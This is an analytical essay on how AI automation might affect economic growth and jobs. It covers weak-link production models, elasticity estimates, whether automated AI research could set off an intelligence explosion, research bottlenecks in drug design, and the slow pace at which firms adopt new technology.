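If automation had gone no further after 1987, the car industry would have lost 57 per cent of its later productivity growth, retail and software about half, and the computer industry 20 per cent. If these estimates are roughly right, the weak-link argument is less reassuring for workers than it may seem. Bottlenecks limited the gains from better machines, but the economy still grew because machines took over the bottleneck tasks too.

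### What infinitely productive machines would add

Jones and Tonetti work out in three steps how much output would rise if machines could do some tasks in unlimited quantity at no cost. Let s be the share of total spending that goes to those tasks.

1. In a competitive economy, each group of tasks receives a share of spending equal to its share of the sum in the production function. The tasks about to become free account for s of that sum, and all the others for 1 − s.
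2. As the quantity of the free tasks goes to infinity, the negative exponent sends their term to zero. The sum shrinks to 1 − s of its old value.
3. Output is the sum raised to the power σ/(σ−1), so output rises by a factor of (1−s)^(σ/(σ−1)), which is the same as (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy. If it became free and unlimited, output would rise by 0.9 per cent with σ at 0.3, or by 2 per cent with σ at 0.5. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely on a computer, accounts for half of all labour income, or a third of the economy. If all of that work became free and unlimited, output would be multiplied by (1.5)^(0.3/0.7) with σ at 0.3, a rise of about 19 per cent, though they print the multiple as 1.18 rather than 1.19.

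| σ | Software (s = 2%) | Cognitive work (s = 1/3) | 95% of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% more output | 11% more | 2.1-fold |
| 0.3 | 0.9% more | 19% more | 3.6-fold |
| 0.5 | 2.0% more | 50% more | 20-fold |
| 0.75 | 6.2% more | 3.4-fold | 8,000-fold |

As σ approaches one, all three gains become infinite. The choice of σ hardly matters for software, where the gain is small in every row, but it matters a great deal for 95 per cent of tasks, so a figure like 3.6-fold is only as reliable as the assumption that σ is 0.3. Once output has risen 3.6-fold, the economy has a permanent case of Baumol's disease: output can grow only as fast as people improve at the last 5 per cent of tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is half a per cent a year.

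In an article published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in the summer of 2026, Charles Jones assumes that cognitive work makes up half of all inputs, and the gain again comes to 19 per cent. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, summarises the article. With a half share, the formula gives this result if σ is 0.2, so the lower elasticity offsets the larger share.

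The formula also holds the quantity of all other tasks fixed, which assumes that the office workers who lose their tasks produce nothing afterwards. If they all moved instead to the remaining human tasks, which also make up a third of the economy, and did them as well as the people already there, the quantity of those tasks would double. The same production function would then give a gain of about 48 per cent instead of 19, so more than half of the possible benefit of free cognitive work would come from what the displaced workers did next. The 3.6-fold limit would rise in the same way if more people could do the last 5 per cent of tasks.

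### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti also simulated the coming decades, because a one-off gain gives little information about timing. In the simulation, a fixed share of output funds research. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, better machines take over more tasks, and output rises, which funds more research. They ran the simulation with two sets of numbers.

If AI continues the historical pattern of private business, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would have been without the acceleration. Jones and Tonetti tried three assumptions about the hardest tasks: that machines eventually take over all of them, that 3 per cent stay human forever, or that the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The three paths are almost indistinguishable for 75 years, so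 growth statistics would give little indication in that time of whether some work is permanently safe from automation.

If all machines improve as fast as computers have, simulated growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Simulated income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so this means only that growth has become too fast for the model to describe. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 per cent, a rate the American economy has not sustained since, so its dates are better read as roughly 10, 20 and 40 years after such a change begins.

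The two futures look like opposites, but the difference between them comes mainly from one measurement. Jones and Tonetti show that the long-run outcome depends on a number, Φ, that is approximately

Φ ≈ (0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) / 3%

Φ is equal to (0.5 + 1.43 × the automation rate) / 3, where the automation rate is the percentage of the tasks still done by people that pass to machines in a year. The 0.5 per cent is people's own improvement, 1.43 is 1/(1−σ), and 3 per cent is the initial growth of total output. Growth eventually settles at a steady rate if Φ is below one and explodes if it is above one. The historical automation rate of 1.7 per cent puts Φ just under one, and computing's 4 per cent puts it at about two. The threshold rate of 1.75 per cent is within any reasonable margin of error of the historical figure. Even in the slow simulation, growth rises towards 19 per cent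 a year if the human share of tasks keeps shrinking, though extremely slowly.

The results have changed with each version. In Jones and Tonetti's version of 15 January 2026, machines improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people, freezing automation would have removed nearly all later productivity growth, and income in 2060 was 19 per cent above trend. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two gave in February, attributes only around half of past growth to automation. The newest simulation figures are in Jones's slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), presented on 1 May. Growth under historical patterns is about a tenth of a percentage point higher than in March. In the fast case, now called "Moore's Law everywhere", growth reaches 13 per cent.

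A July post on the blog Bayesian Investor about a later version of the paper dates that 13 per cent to 2040 and gives σ as 0.2. A lower σ should slow growth in this model, so Jones and Tonetti must have changed other inputs too. The slow case became slower between January and March and changed little in the May slides, while the fast case became faster.

### The fixed list of tasks and the choice of elasticity

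People now repair computers and enter data into spreadsheets, which nobody did in 1900. Jones and Tonetti's model excludes new tasks like these. It assumes that people have always done the same tasks, such as tilling the soil, and that inventions only provide new ways of doing them. They chose this partly for simplicity. Adding tasks could also easily reduce output, because when tasks are weak links, each additional essential task can hold up production. They tried a version in which new products bring new tasks, and report many of the same predictions.

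Leaving out new tasks may be good enough for studying output, but it is a serious omission for studying jobs, because new work is economists' main reason for thinking that displaced people will find work. If new human tasks keep appearing, people's share of all work will fall more slowly than these estimates suggest.

The best evidence that σ is below one comes from computers. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. If cheap computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their budgets on it. Instead, the share of American private business income going to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0. Jones explains this with the example of inverting matrices, which computers do very quickly but only after people decide which matrix to invert.

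Spending on AI chips is rising by about 70 per cent a year while the chips get cheaper. A few years of such growth are consistent with his view as well as the opposing one, because in this model spending on machines can rise when they move into new tasks and fall again as they get better at old ones, as it did around 2000.

The evidence that σ is below one is much stronger than the evidence for any exact value. Jones and Tonetti cite a review by Gechert and colleagues (2022) that supports a value of 0.3 for substitution between capital and labour, and other studies that find 0.4 to 0.7. In their model, these estimates are upper limits on σ because they include the effect of tasks switching from people to machines. But given enough time, firms and customers find ways around a scarce task. For example, a recording lets one quartet play to millions of people, and most music people hear today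 is recorded. σ may therefore be higher over decades than it looks over a few years, and the table above shows how quickly the limits on output recede as σ rises.

### ChatGPT's estimates

The automation shares are a bigger worry than σ. When Jones and Tonetti halve the automation rate that ChatGPT reported, the gap between how fast machines and people improve falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1 in private business, and becomes negative in software. The finding that machines improve at least 3 points a year faster than people then no longer holds in any industry they studied.

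An error of that size is quite possible. ChatGPT estimated that machines did 81 per cent of tasks in 2023. An assessor who started from the same figure for 1950 but put the 2023 share at 64 per cent would get half the automation rate. It isn't clear how to determine whether machines do 64 or 81 per cent of the work of a shop or a farm, especially when every task on the list counts equally. Jones and Tonetti wrote in January that the use of ChatGPT was the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times, which will measure the consistency of the answers but not their accuracy.

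The 87 per cent figure therefore deserves less confidence than the formula for infinite automation, which uses spending shares from the national accounts and needs no estimate of how many tasks machines have taken over.

### Whether the past is a guide to AI

Coey and Bayesian Investor both object that Jones and Tonetti calibrate their model on a period before modern AI, with data that end between 2017 and 2023. Bayesian Investor argues that AI changed about a decade ago from systems that each did one task to systems whose learning carries over between tasks, and that most of the economic effect had not yet appeared when the data end. Coey argues that AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work, in which case the parameters that describe how ideas build on each other will not stay at their historical values. Coey adds that the model cannot represent AI speeding up its own improvement,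 since it treats all ideas alike.

Jones and Tonetti can partly answer this objection with their fast simulation, which is meant as a break with the past. History also supports them. American income per person has grown at about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through electricity, engines, antibiotics and the internet, each of which people at the time could have called unprecedented. Jones's slides suggest that such inventions may have kept growth from slowing. According to the blog Future Economist, Jones has acknowledged that technologists were right about how fast AI would develop in the last few years. But they could be right about what AI can do and still be wrong about growth, and Jones thinks they may overlook obstacles to using it widely.

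Coey objects that the model spreads new ideas across all tasks in a fixed pattern. Removing a bottleneck is very profitable, so inventors and investors should concentrate on the tasks that hold back output. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Farboodi, Koh and Xia, supports this argument with a model in which machines learn tasks from data. When tasks are complements in this model, firms put more capital into the tasks for which they have the least data, and automation keeps spreading until it is complete.

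Jones and Tonetti could answer that removing bottlenecks has always been profitable, so the data since 1950 already include the effect of people trying. Financial incentives also do not guarantee quick progress. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which companies were still working on more than 20 years after the desert race of 2005, even though driving is one of the most common jobs. This reply is strong against the idea that incentives alone will quickly remove bottlenecks, but it is weaker if one general system can learn many tasks at once, because work on one bottleneck then also helps with the next.

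Coey also proposes adding digital workers to the model as a third input alongside capital and human labour, with their own law of growth. In software, AI can already work much like an additional employee, and its copies can multiply far faster than people. In Jones and Tonetti's terms, though, a digital worker is a very productive machine. It relieves a weak link only if it can do that particular task, so more digital programmers would not help rewire a house.

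Coey's last objection is that the model gives each task wholly to a person or wholly to a machine, while people often use AI as a partner. If AI makes a nurse better at the part of the job that still needs a nurse, the weak link gets stronger. Jones and Tonetti can divide the nurse's work into smaller tasks for the machine or the person, and they told ChatGPT to do this for partly automated tasks. But this works only if the parts can be separated. A nurse who makes a better judgement with advice from an AI has improved at a human task, and the assumed rate of human improvement, half a per cent a year, would then be too low.

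### When the weak link is not a person

The blog Bayesian Investor accepts the model's structure but expects very different results. It predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, because robots should be able to do general work as well as a typical person by around the end of the 2020s. Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that seem likely to need people for several decades: helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sport. Bayesian Investor expects machines to beat people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks are needed for economic growth, and says that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link.

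That last claim goes too far when applied to output. The blog itself expects energy to become a weak link after 2030, and σ would still determine how much scarce energy held back everything else. Conversable Economist makes the same point about land and natural resources, which AI cannot create. Robots would also take time to build. Even if a capable one existed in 2030 and production doubled every year, people would still do much of the world's manual work well into the 2030s.

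As Bayesian Investor points out, however, what matters most for workers is whether the bottleneck is human labor. A growth forecast that is low because of weak links is reassuring about jobs only if those links are people. For example, a shortage of electricians and a shortage of electricity both slow construction, but the first raises electricians' pay while the second gives them no more work.

### Slow growth in output, steady loss of tasks

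Even when the weak links are people, they limit how much the economy produces but don't stop machines from taking over tasks that machines can already do. In Jones and Tonetti's data, people in private business and in farming have lost around 2 per cent of their remaining tasks to machines each year since 1950, though the rate has been a little lower since 2000. In computing and software, the recent rate is above 4 per cent.

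| Remaining tasks lost each year | Lost during four years of retraining | Time for half to go | Lost over a 40-year career |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | 35 years | 55% |
| 4% | 15% | 17 years | 80% |

These are only the starting rates, since automation speeds up in both simulations. In the slow simulation, growth looks almost normal for half a century while machines take over more than half of what people now do, so the change would be hard to see from output alone.

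Automating some of a job's tasks does not necessarily eliminate the job, though. American workers have lost tasks to automation at a rate of around 2 per cent since 1950 without lasting mass unemployment, mostly because jobs consist of many tasks and people spend more time on those that remain. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but reading scans was only part of the job, and Jones points out that there are now more radiologists, earning more. Jones thinks that automating three-quarters of a job's tasks can raise the pay for the rest, whereas automating all of them, as may happen to Uber drivers, lowers pay. Benjamin Jones (2026), in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, likewise argues that bottlenecks could make automation good for workers. But a firm may also respond to lost tasks by keeping fewer people.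 His article opens with the payments company Block, which announced that it would go from 10,000 employees to fewer than 6,000 because of AI tools.

Nobody in Jones and Tonetti's model is ever unemployed, because wages adjust until everyone has a task. If machines can never do 3 per cent of tasks, people eventually move into those tasks and receive almost all of the economy's income. This is the most favourable outcome for labour in any of the simulations. It assumes that a bookkeeper whose work has gone to a machine can immediately become an electrician or a kindergarten teacher and do the job as well as anyone.

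## Whether automated research can remove the bottlenecks

Inventions have often removed bottlenecks, as recording did by letting one string quartet performance reach many listeners. If machines could do research, they might find substitutes for scarce memory, design cheaper power stations and learn the tasks that still need a person. This argument applies to every bottleneck at once, so it is harder to rebut than one about a single input. Its strength depends on how much faster research would become and whether the speedup would last.

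### A loop that can speed up or fade

Much of the debate concerns AI research, because the machines would be improving themselves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce as they get better and faster at AI research, and that workforce builds better systems. An intelligence explosion occurs if this loop keeps accelerating. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines.

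Many technologies help to improve themselves without setting off explosive growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, gives the example of the Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, and it must have helped Xerox's own staff design the next copier, but that effect died out almost at once. The same could happen with digital researchers. The first generation might help make the second twice as good, the second might help make the third only 50% better, and the gains might keep shrinking from there.

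Gains from automated research may fade, partly because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues respond in *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report, that a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. But a second 18-fold increase would need 324 times the original computing power. With a fixed number of chips, further growth would have to come from better software.

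Economists express this condition as a rate of return, r. Each time the total research ever done doubles, the research AI can do per chip doubles r times. If r is above one, each round of progress yields more research capacity than the next round requires. The table assumes that machines do all the research on a fixed number of chips, that r stays constant, and that the first doubling takes a year.

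| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | The tenth doubling takes | All ten take (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 14 years | 53 years |
| 1 | The same | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.07 | 4% shorter | 8 months | 8 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 16 days | 3.3 years |

With r at 1.07, growth is technically explosive, but for the first several doublings it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary exponential growth.

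The third row uses the central estimate from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which splits AI progress into capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that machines can do, and efficiency is how much research each chip yields on those tasks. An intelligence explosion needs a return above one on both, because efficiency gains alone leave research limited by the tasks people still have to do, while capability gains alone spread the same chips over more tasks without increasing the number of digital researchers.

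Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency by comparing growth in the efficiency of AI software, about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in the staff of leading labs, about 2.4-fold. This gives the return of 1.07, with a plausible range of 0.45 to 2.52. The estimated return on capability is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. That estimate rests largely on measurements by METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit, which finds that the length of task AI can complete has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Both returns exceed one in 49 per cent of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading that as a probability. Earlier central estimates of the efficiency return range from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models. On the table's assumptions, ten doublings would take about 20 years with a return of 0.83 and about three and a half years with a return of 1.89.

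### Researchers and experiments at four AI labs

These estimates leave out the computing power that experiments use. Someone with an idea for a better training method usually has to train a model to find out whether it works. A million digital researchers could make rapid progress on today's chips if careful thought can replace most experiments. Otherwise, most of them would be waiting for computing power to run their experiments.

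Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily computing and researchers can replace each other, using data on what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over those years, so they measured how far the labs shifted towards it. In the first version of the analysis, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so a 1 per cent rise in wages relative to the price of computing goes with about 2.6 per cent more research computing per employee. On this estimate, researchers and computing are good substitutes, and an intelligence explosion is possible if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly.

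The second version counts experiments instead of calculations. A lab that wants to improve its largest model has to test ideas on something close to that size. Because the largest models have grown enormously, a near-frontier experiment has become more expensive, even relative to a researcher, although each calculation has become cheaper. The estimated elasticity is now −0.10. The model does not allow a negative elasticity, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

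The data are too weak to show which version is correct, with only 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most labs' research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of what each lab used for training. In the second version, that assumption holds the number of possible frontier experiments constant. It also puts training computing on both sides of the equation, which makes a close fit almost automatic. If the first version were correct, adding training computing to the equation should have left the estimate unchanged, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to about zero.

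### Where the loop could stall

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote, presents a broader model. It treats the strength of the loop as the product of three responses: how much research effort improves algorithms, how much better algorithms raise AI's capabilities, and how much those capabilities add to research effort. If any of the three falls towards zero, which several shortages could cause, the loop fades however strong the others are.

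Human labour still limits research if AI can carry it out but people have to judge which problems are worth pursuing. Experiments are also a limit if Whitfill and Wu's second version is right, and OpenAI's spending gives that version some support. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10 per cent of the company's research and development computing in 2024 went on final training runs, with the rest on experiments. A lab would be unlikely to spend that much on experiments if it could cheaply replace them with more thinking, though machines may make thinking far cheaper than it was in 2024.

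Automated researchers need chips too, so a brilliant one helps less if a lab can afford to run only a few copies. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Data could also run short. Filtering training text seems to give a one-time gain, whereas AI might be able to produce new training exercises for itself.

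Cunningham and colleagues also roughly checked whether the loop already sustains itself. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score, and calculated that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, so reaching the threshold would have required more than a ninefold gain in productivity between the two models. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them about four times as productive, or 9 per cent a point. The engineers' figure is probably an overestimate, so the loop was most likely well short of sustaining itself, although the gain per point seems to be rising.

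Even a loop that passed the threshold might produce only a brief burst of progress. Suppose that training a model involves two processes of equal cost, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Once that process costs almost nothing, the total cost will have fallen by about half, and it can't fall much further until someone improves the other process. Some processes are also close to their limits. For example, a program that uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed on that chip.

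Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could improve very quickly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, including much of AI research, but slowly at messier work. In that case, explosive progress in algorithms might barely affect economic growth.

### The slow steps in making a drug

Outside computing, research often has to wait for cells, animals or people. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies the weak-link model to research. In his main example, about a third of research spending goes on machines and other non-labour inputs, and the elasticity of substitution between research tasks is 0.5, close to what he and a co-author found for the median scientific field. That estimate comes from comparing teams of people, so it may not hold for machines. He asks how much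 faster research would go on the same budget if machines became infinitely good at some of its tasks.

| Tasks at which machines become infinitely good | Initial speed of research |
|---|---|
| Half of those that machines and materials already cover | 1.44 times |
| All of those | 2.25 times |
| All of those, plus a quarter of what researchers do | 4 times |
| All of those, plus nine-tenths of what researchers do | 225 times |

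The number of tasks AI can take over matters far more here than how well it does them. A tenfold acceleration requires AI to take over about half of researchers' tasks, however good it is at them. Smaller gains would still be important. If productivity growth rose by a factor of about 1.44, from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year, living standards in 150 years would be roughly 50 times today's.

Designing a cancer drug starts with finding the mutation responsible and working out the structure of the protein it affects. Researchers then look for a compound that blocks the harm without serious side effects, and test it in cells, animals and people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, made one of these steps much faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed about 80 years to match what it did in one year. Jones, by contrast, uses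 AlphaFold as an example of how bottlenecks limit progress, because such a large gain at one step did little by itself to speed up drug design as a whole.

Both are right about AlphaFold, but they differ on how many of the remaining steps AI can shorten. Suppose, for illustration, that a drug takes four years to design and six to test. Instant design would cut the total from ten years to six. Better design could also send fewer useless compounds into trials. If half of all candidates worked instead of one in ten, the same number of trials would yield five times as many drugs, though the first would still take six years to arrive.

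A fixed testing time delays the benefits of better research but doesn't necessarily reduce their number. It does limit the pace of progress when each generation of drugs depends on the results of the previous trials, because the next trial can't start until the last one ends, however intelligent the researchers are. Institutions also add delays. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results, possibly in part because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead.

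MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could replace some experiments with simulations, learn more from existing data and plan each trial with the equivalent of millions of years of thought. In their main calculation, research effort must grow about 1,000-fold to fit a century of progress into a decade, and they allow another tenfold because experiments and equipment slow research. But that allowance assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly one, which means that enough thinking can always make up for missing experiments, and this is the point in dispute. With their split of 70 per cent thinking and 30 per cent physical inputs, but an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited thinking alone would raise total research effort only 3.3-fold. They concede in a footnote that the case "no longer seems clear" in another model they tried, where extra researchers have less and less to do while experiments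 run.

### What the mathematical proofs show

Mathematics has almost no physical steps, so it shows what happens when research needs little besides thinking. The 2026 results listed by Genewein and colleagues include a proof by OpenAI's AI that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, can become infinite in finite time. AI also proposed a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. That proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One batch of AI work produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts.

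These results are strong evidence that difficult reasoning is not a lasting bottleneck. They also show how fast a field can move when a machine can get from an idea to a checked result entirely on a computer. They don't settle the argument about drugs, because Jones expected results like these. He names pure mathematics and software design as fields where very capable AI could multiply progress enormously, and drug development and particle physics as fields where it might not.

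Proofs of existing conjectures also don't test what Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier, the possibility that systems trained on human ideas cannot form fundamentally new concepts, because people had already defined the terms and posed the questions. New concepts about the physical world would also need to be tested in experiments, which are limited by how fast chemicals react and organisms grow.

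The proofs do make Jones's argument easier to test. While AI reasoned poorly, a shortage of either intelligence or experiments could have explained slow progress in medicine. If AI keeps solving famous mathematical problems and new drugs arrive no faster, a shortage of intelligence becomes a much less likely explanation. AI research lies somewhere between mathematics and medicine, because its experiments run on computers but still take chips and time.

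### The case for explosive growth

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) define explosive growth as world output rising at least 30 per cent above its previous peak in a single year. They think widespread automation followed by such growth is about as likely as not this century, and they give three arguments for it.

Their first argument is that growth could become explosive even if ideas keep getting harder to find, because the economy as a whole could accelerate where research alone would not. By Bloom and colleagues' figures, doubling research effort in the American economy gives only about a third of a doubling in productivity (0.32). But if AI can do people's work, extra output can also pay for more workers, in the form of chips and robots. If doubling all physical inputs doubles output, new ideas raise output further, and growth accelerates. Growth would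 still accelerate if doubling physical inputs gave somewhat less than a doubling of output, as long as that return and the 0.32 from research add up to more than one.

The second argument is that adding digital workers could speed up growth even without new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu use a rough figure for how much computing a human brain does to estimate that the hardware for one digital worker would cost about $15,000. An economy that invested a fifth of its output could add such workers fast enough to grow by more than 30 per cent a year. If the brain does ten times as much computing as they assume, growth would not have reached that rate at 2023 hardware prices, but hardware has been getting cheaper.

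Both arguments assume AI that can replace people across nearly the whole economy, so they describe what would happen once the weak links were gone. The third argument allows some weak links to remain. If machines did 90 per cent of tasks in unlimited quantity, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5, output would rise 100-fold. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a tenfold rise for the same numbers, because it leaves out the people and equipment that would move from the automated tasks to the remaining 10 per cent. If displaced workers retrained slowly, output would rise more slowly.

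Erdil and Besiroglu complain that critics rarely calculate how much growth a shortage of land or energy would still permit. MacAskill and Moorhouse attempt this calculation for an industrial explosion, in which robots build the factories that make more robots and output might double every few years or even months. People produce energy equal to about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and solar panels covering less than 2 per cent of the oceans could supply 100 times the energy the world uses now. The panels would need about 20 billion tons of copper, three times the 6.6 billion tons in known and estimated deposits. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that better mining will extract more copper from ordinary rock or that engineers will find a substitute.

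This again relies on future inventions, but the conclusion about growth doesn't depend on them. Even if copper limited energy to 33 times today's level, that would allow five doublings. Natural resources limit the size of the economy, but the limit is too high to protect many jobs. Slow factory building and experiments are more likely to matter within a working lifetime, since they affect how soon this growth could begin.

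The objection that progress will be uneven is harder for optimists to answer. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a century of progress could fit into a decade even if medicine didn't advance, because overall progress is an average across fields. Benjamin Jones replies that the economy also has weak links, so output depends most on the fields that advance slowly. Jones has the better argument about output, and MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that a sector can shrink as a share of the economy when its productivity rises. But programmers could still lose work to AI even if drug trials got no faster.

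## How quickly firms and people take up new machines

A programmer loses work to AI only when an employer changes how it gets programs written, which may happen long after AI can write them. The employer has to buy a product, its staff have to learn to use it, and someone has to reorganize the work around it. The longer these steps take, the longer it takes better machines to start doing people's tasks, and the weaker the second premise of the outpacing argument becomes.

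### From a method to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the development and spread of a technology into four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns the method into a product. Adoption happens when people decide to use the product, and diffusion happens when organisations, laws and habits change enough for the wider economy to benefit. Each stage limits how quickly the technology can have an effect, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, even if its abilities keep improving quickly. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which had large effects.

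Most displacement of employees happens when a firm reorganises its work around a machine, which comes after its staff have started using it. For example, a language model becomes able to read insurance claims, and a software firm builds it into a product. An insurer's clerks start using the product to draft letters, and finish a little earlier. Their jobs are at risk only once the insurer sends simple claims straight to the machine and stops replacing clerks who leave. Freelancers can lose work sooner, because a customer who pastes a document into a chatbot instead of paying a translator doesn't have to reorganise anything.

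### Forty years of factory electrification

The electric motor is the standard example of a slow last stage. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, wrote *Computer and Dynamo* (1989) and a better-known 1990 version, "The Dynamo and the Computer", to explain why measured productivity was growing slowly while computers were improving rapidly. He argued that the same thing had happened with electricity.

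Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to the history site HNN. Yet *The dynamo the computer and ChatGPT* reports that at the turn of the century only 3 per cent of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of factories' mechanical power. Motors did not supply more than half of the mechanical power in American factories until around 1920.

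A steam-powered factory ran on one huge engine, which turned shafts and belts that drove every machine at the same speed. Owners stacked the floors around the engine and placed machines where the shafts could reach them. Many first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and changed nothing else. Buteau notes in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* that this brought almost no measurable gain. The gain came when owners gave each machine its own small motor, which let them do without the overhead shafts, spread the factory over a single storey, and line up machines in the order in which materials moved.

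An owner with a sound multi-storey building had little reason to abandon it, so the new layout spread largely as firms built new factories. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the marked acceleration of American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to these factories, which saved on buildings and equipment and raised output per worker.

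Some of those forty years was spent building power stations and stringing wires, which has no close equivalent for software delivered over the internet. The redesign of factories is a better guide to AI. David's later paper, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, defended the comparison against critics who thought electrification and computerisation had little in common.

### The productivity J-curve

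Reorganising work also costs money before it brings a return. "The Productivity J-Curve" (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) describes how this distorts productivity statistics. Firms that adopt a major technology spend heavily on training, new procedures and custom software. National statistics count the wages of the people who do this work but leave out much of what they create, so they understate productivity. When those investments raise output years later, the statistics overstate productivity growth.

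Suppose 100 people make 100 units a month. Their firm takes ten of them off production for two years to redesign the work, and output falls to 90. When they return, everyone is 20 per cent more productive than at the start, so the firm makes 120. Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent and then rises by a third, forming a J shape on a graph.

A new technology can raise employment at first and reduce it later. If the same firm can sell only 100 units a month throughout, it needs 110 people during the redesign and about 83 afterwards. Employment records from the first two years would suggest that the technology creates jobs. An early dip in productivity doesn't show that a boom is coming, since a firm that wasted its money on a useless system would see the same dip.

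### Liability, trust and cost

A machine that outperforms people on tests may still need a person to oversee it. Garicano (2025) writes in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* that hospitals keep a radiologist in charge of each scan because of liability and the variety of real cases. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, yet Prospect reports that the clinic employs 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton predicted the end of the profession.

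Garicano also describes a "packaging cost", the expense of turning a messy need into a task that a machine can attempt. Someone must specify the job, supply the right data, check the result and make it safe to pay for. If packaging a task costs more than the machine's answer is worth, the task stays with whoever does it now. A more capable machine changes this only if it raises the value of the answer or does some of the packaging itself.

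Trust grows slowly where mistakes are serious. Most American doctors use AI, but much of that use is for chores such as transcribing notes. About 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They also point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology. Everyone can see the drawbacks of keeping it, but no airline or airport can modernise it alone.

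Until recently, high costs greatly slowed automation. Svanberg and colleagues (2024) studied tasks that computer vision could already do, such as visually inspecting products, and found that at the prices of the time, American firms would have gained from automating only about 23 per cent of them, measured by wages. A vision system had to be built and trained for each use. A $50,000 system would be worth buying for a factory that would save $200,000 a year on inspectors, but not for a workshop that would save $2,000. Thompson and colleagues cite the study's estimate that human labour would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

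That can be true only of a shrinking share of tasks, because a cost that halves every year for 20 years falls about a million-fold. The estimate also predates cheap general-purpose models, which thousands of firms can use for different tasks without building a system for each. According to Epoch AI, the price of a given level of language-model performance has been falling much faster than the yearly halving in the study's optimistic case. For office work, the price of machine time is now often a smaller obstacle than packaging and checking.

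### How many firms and workers use AI

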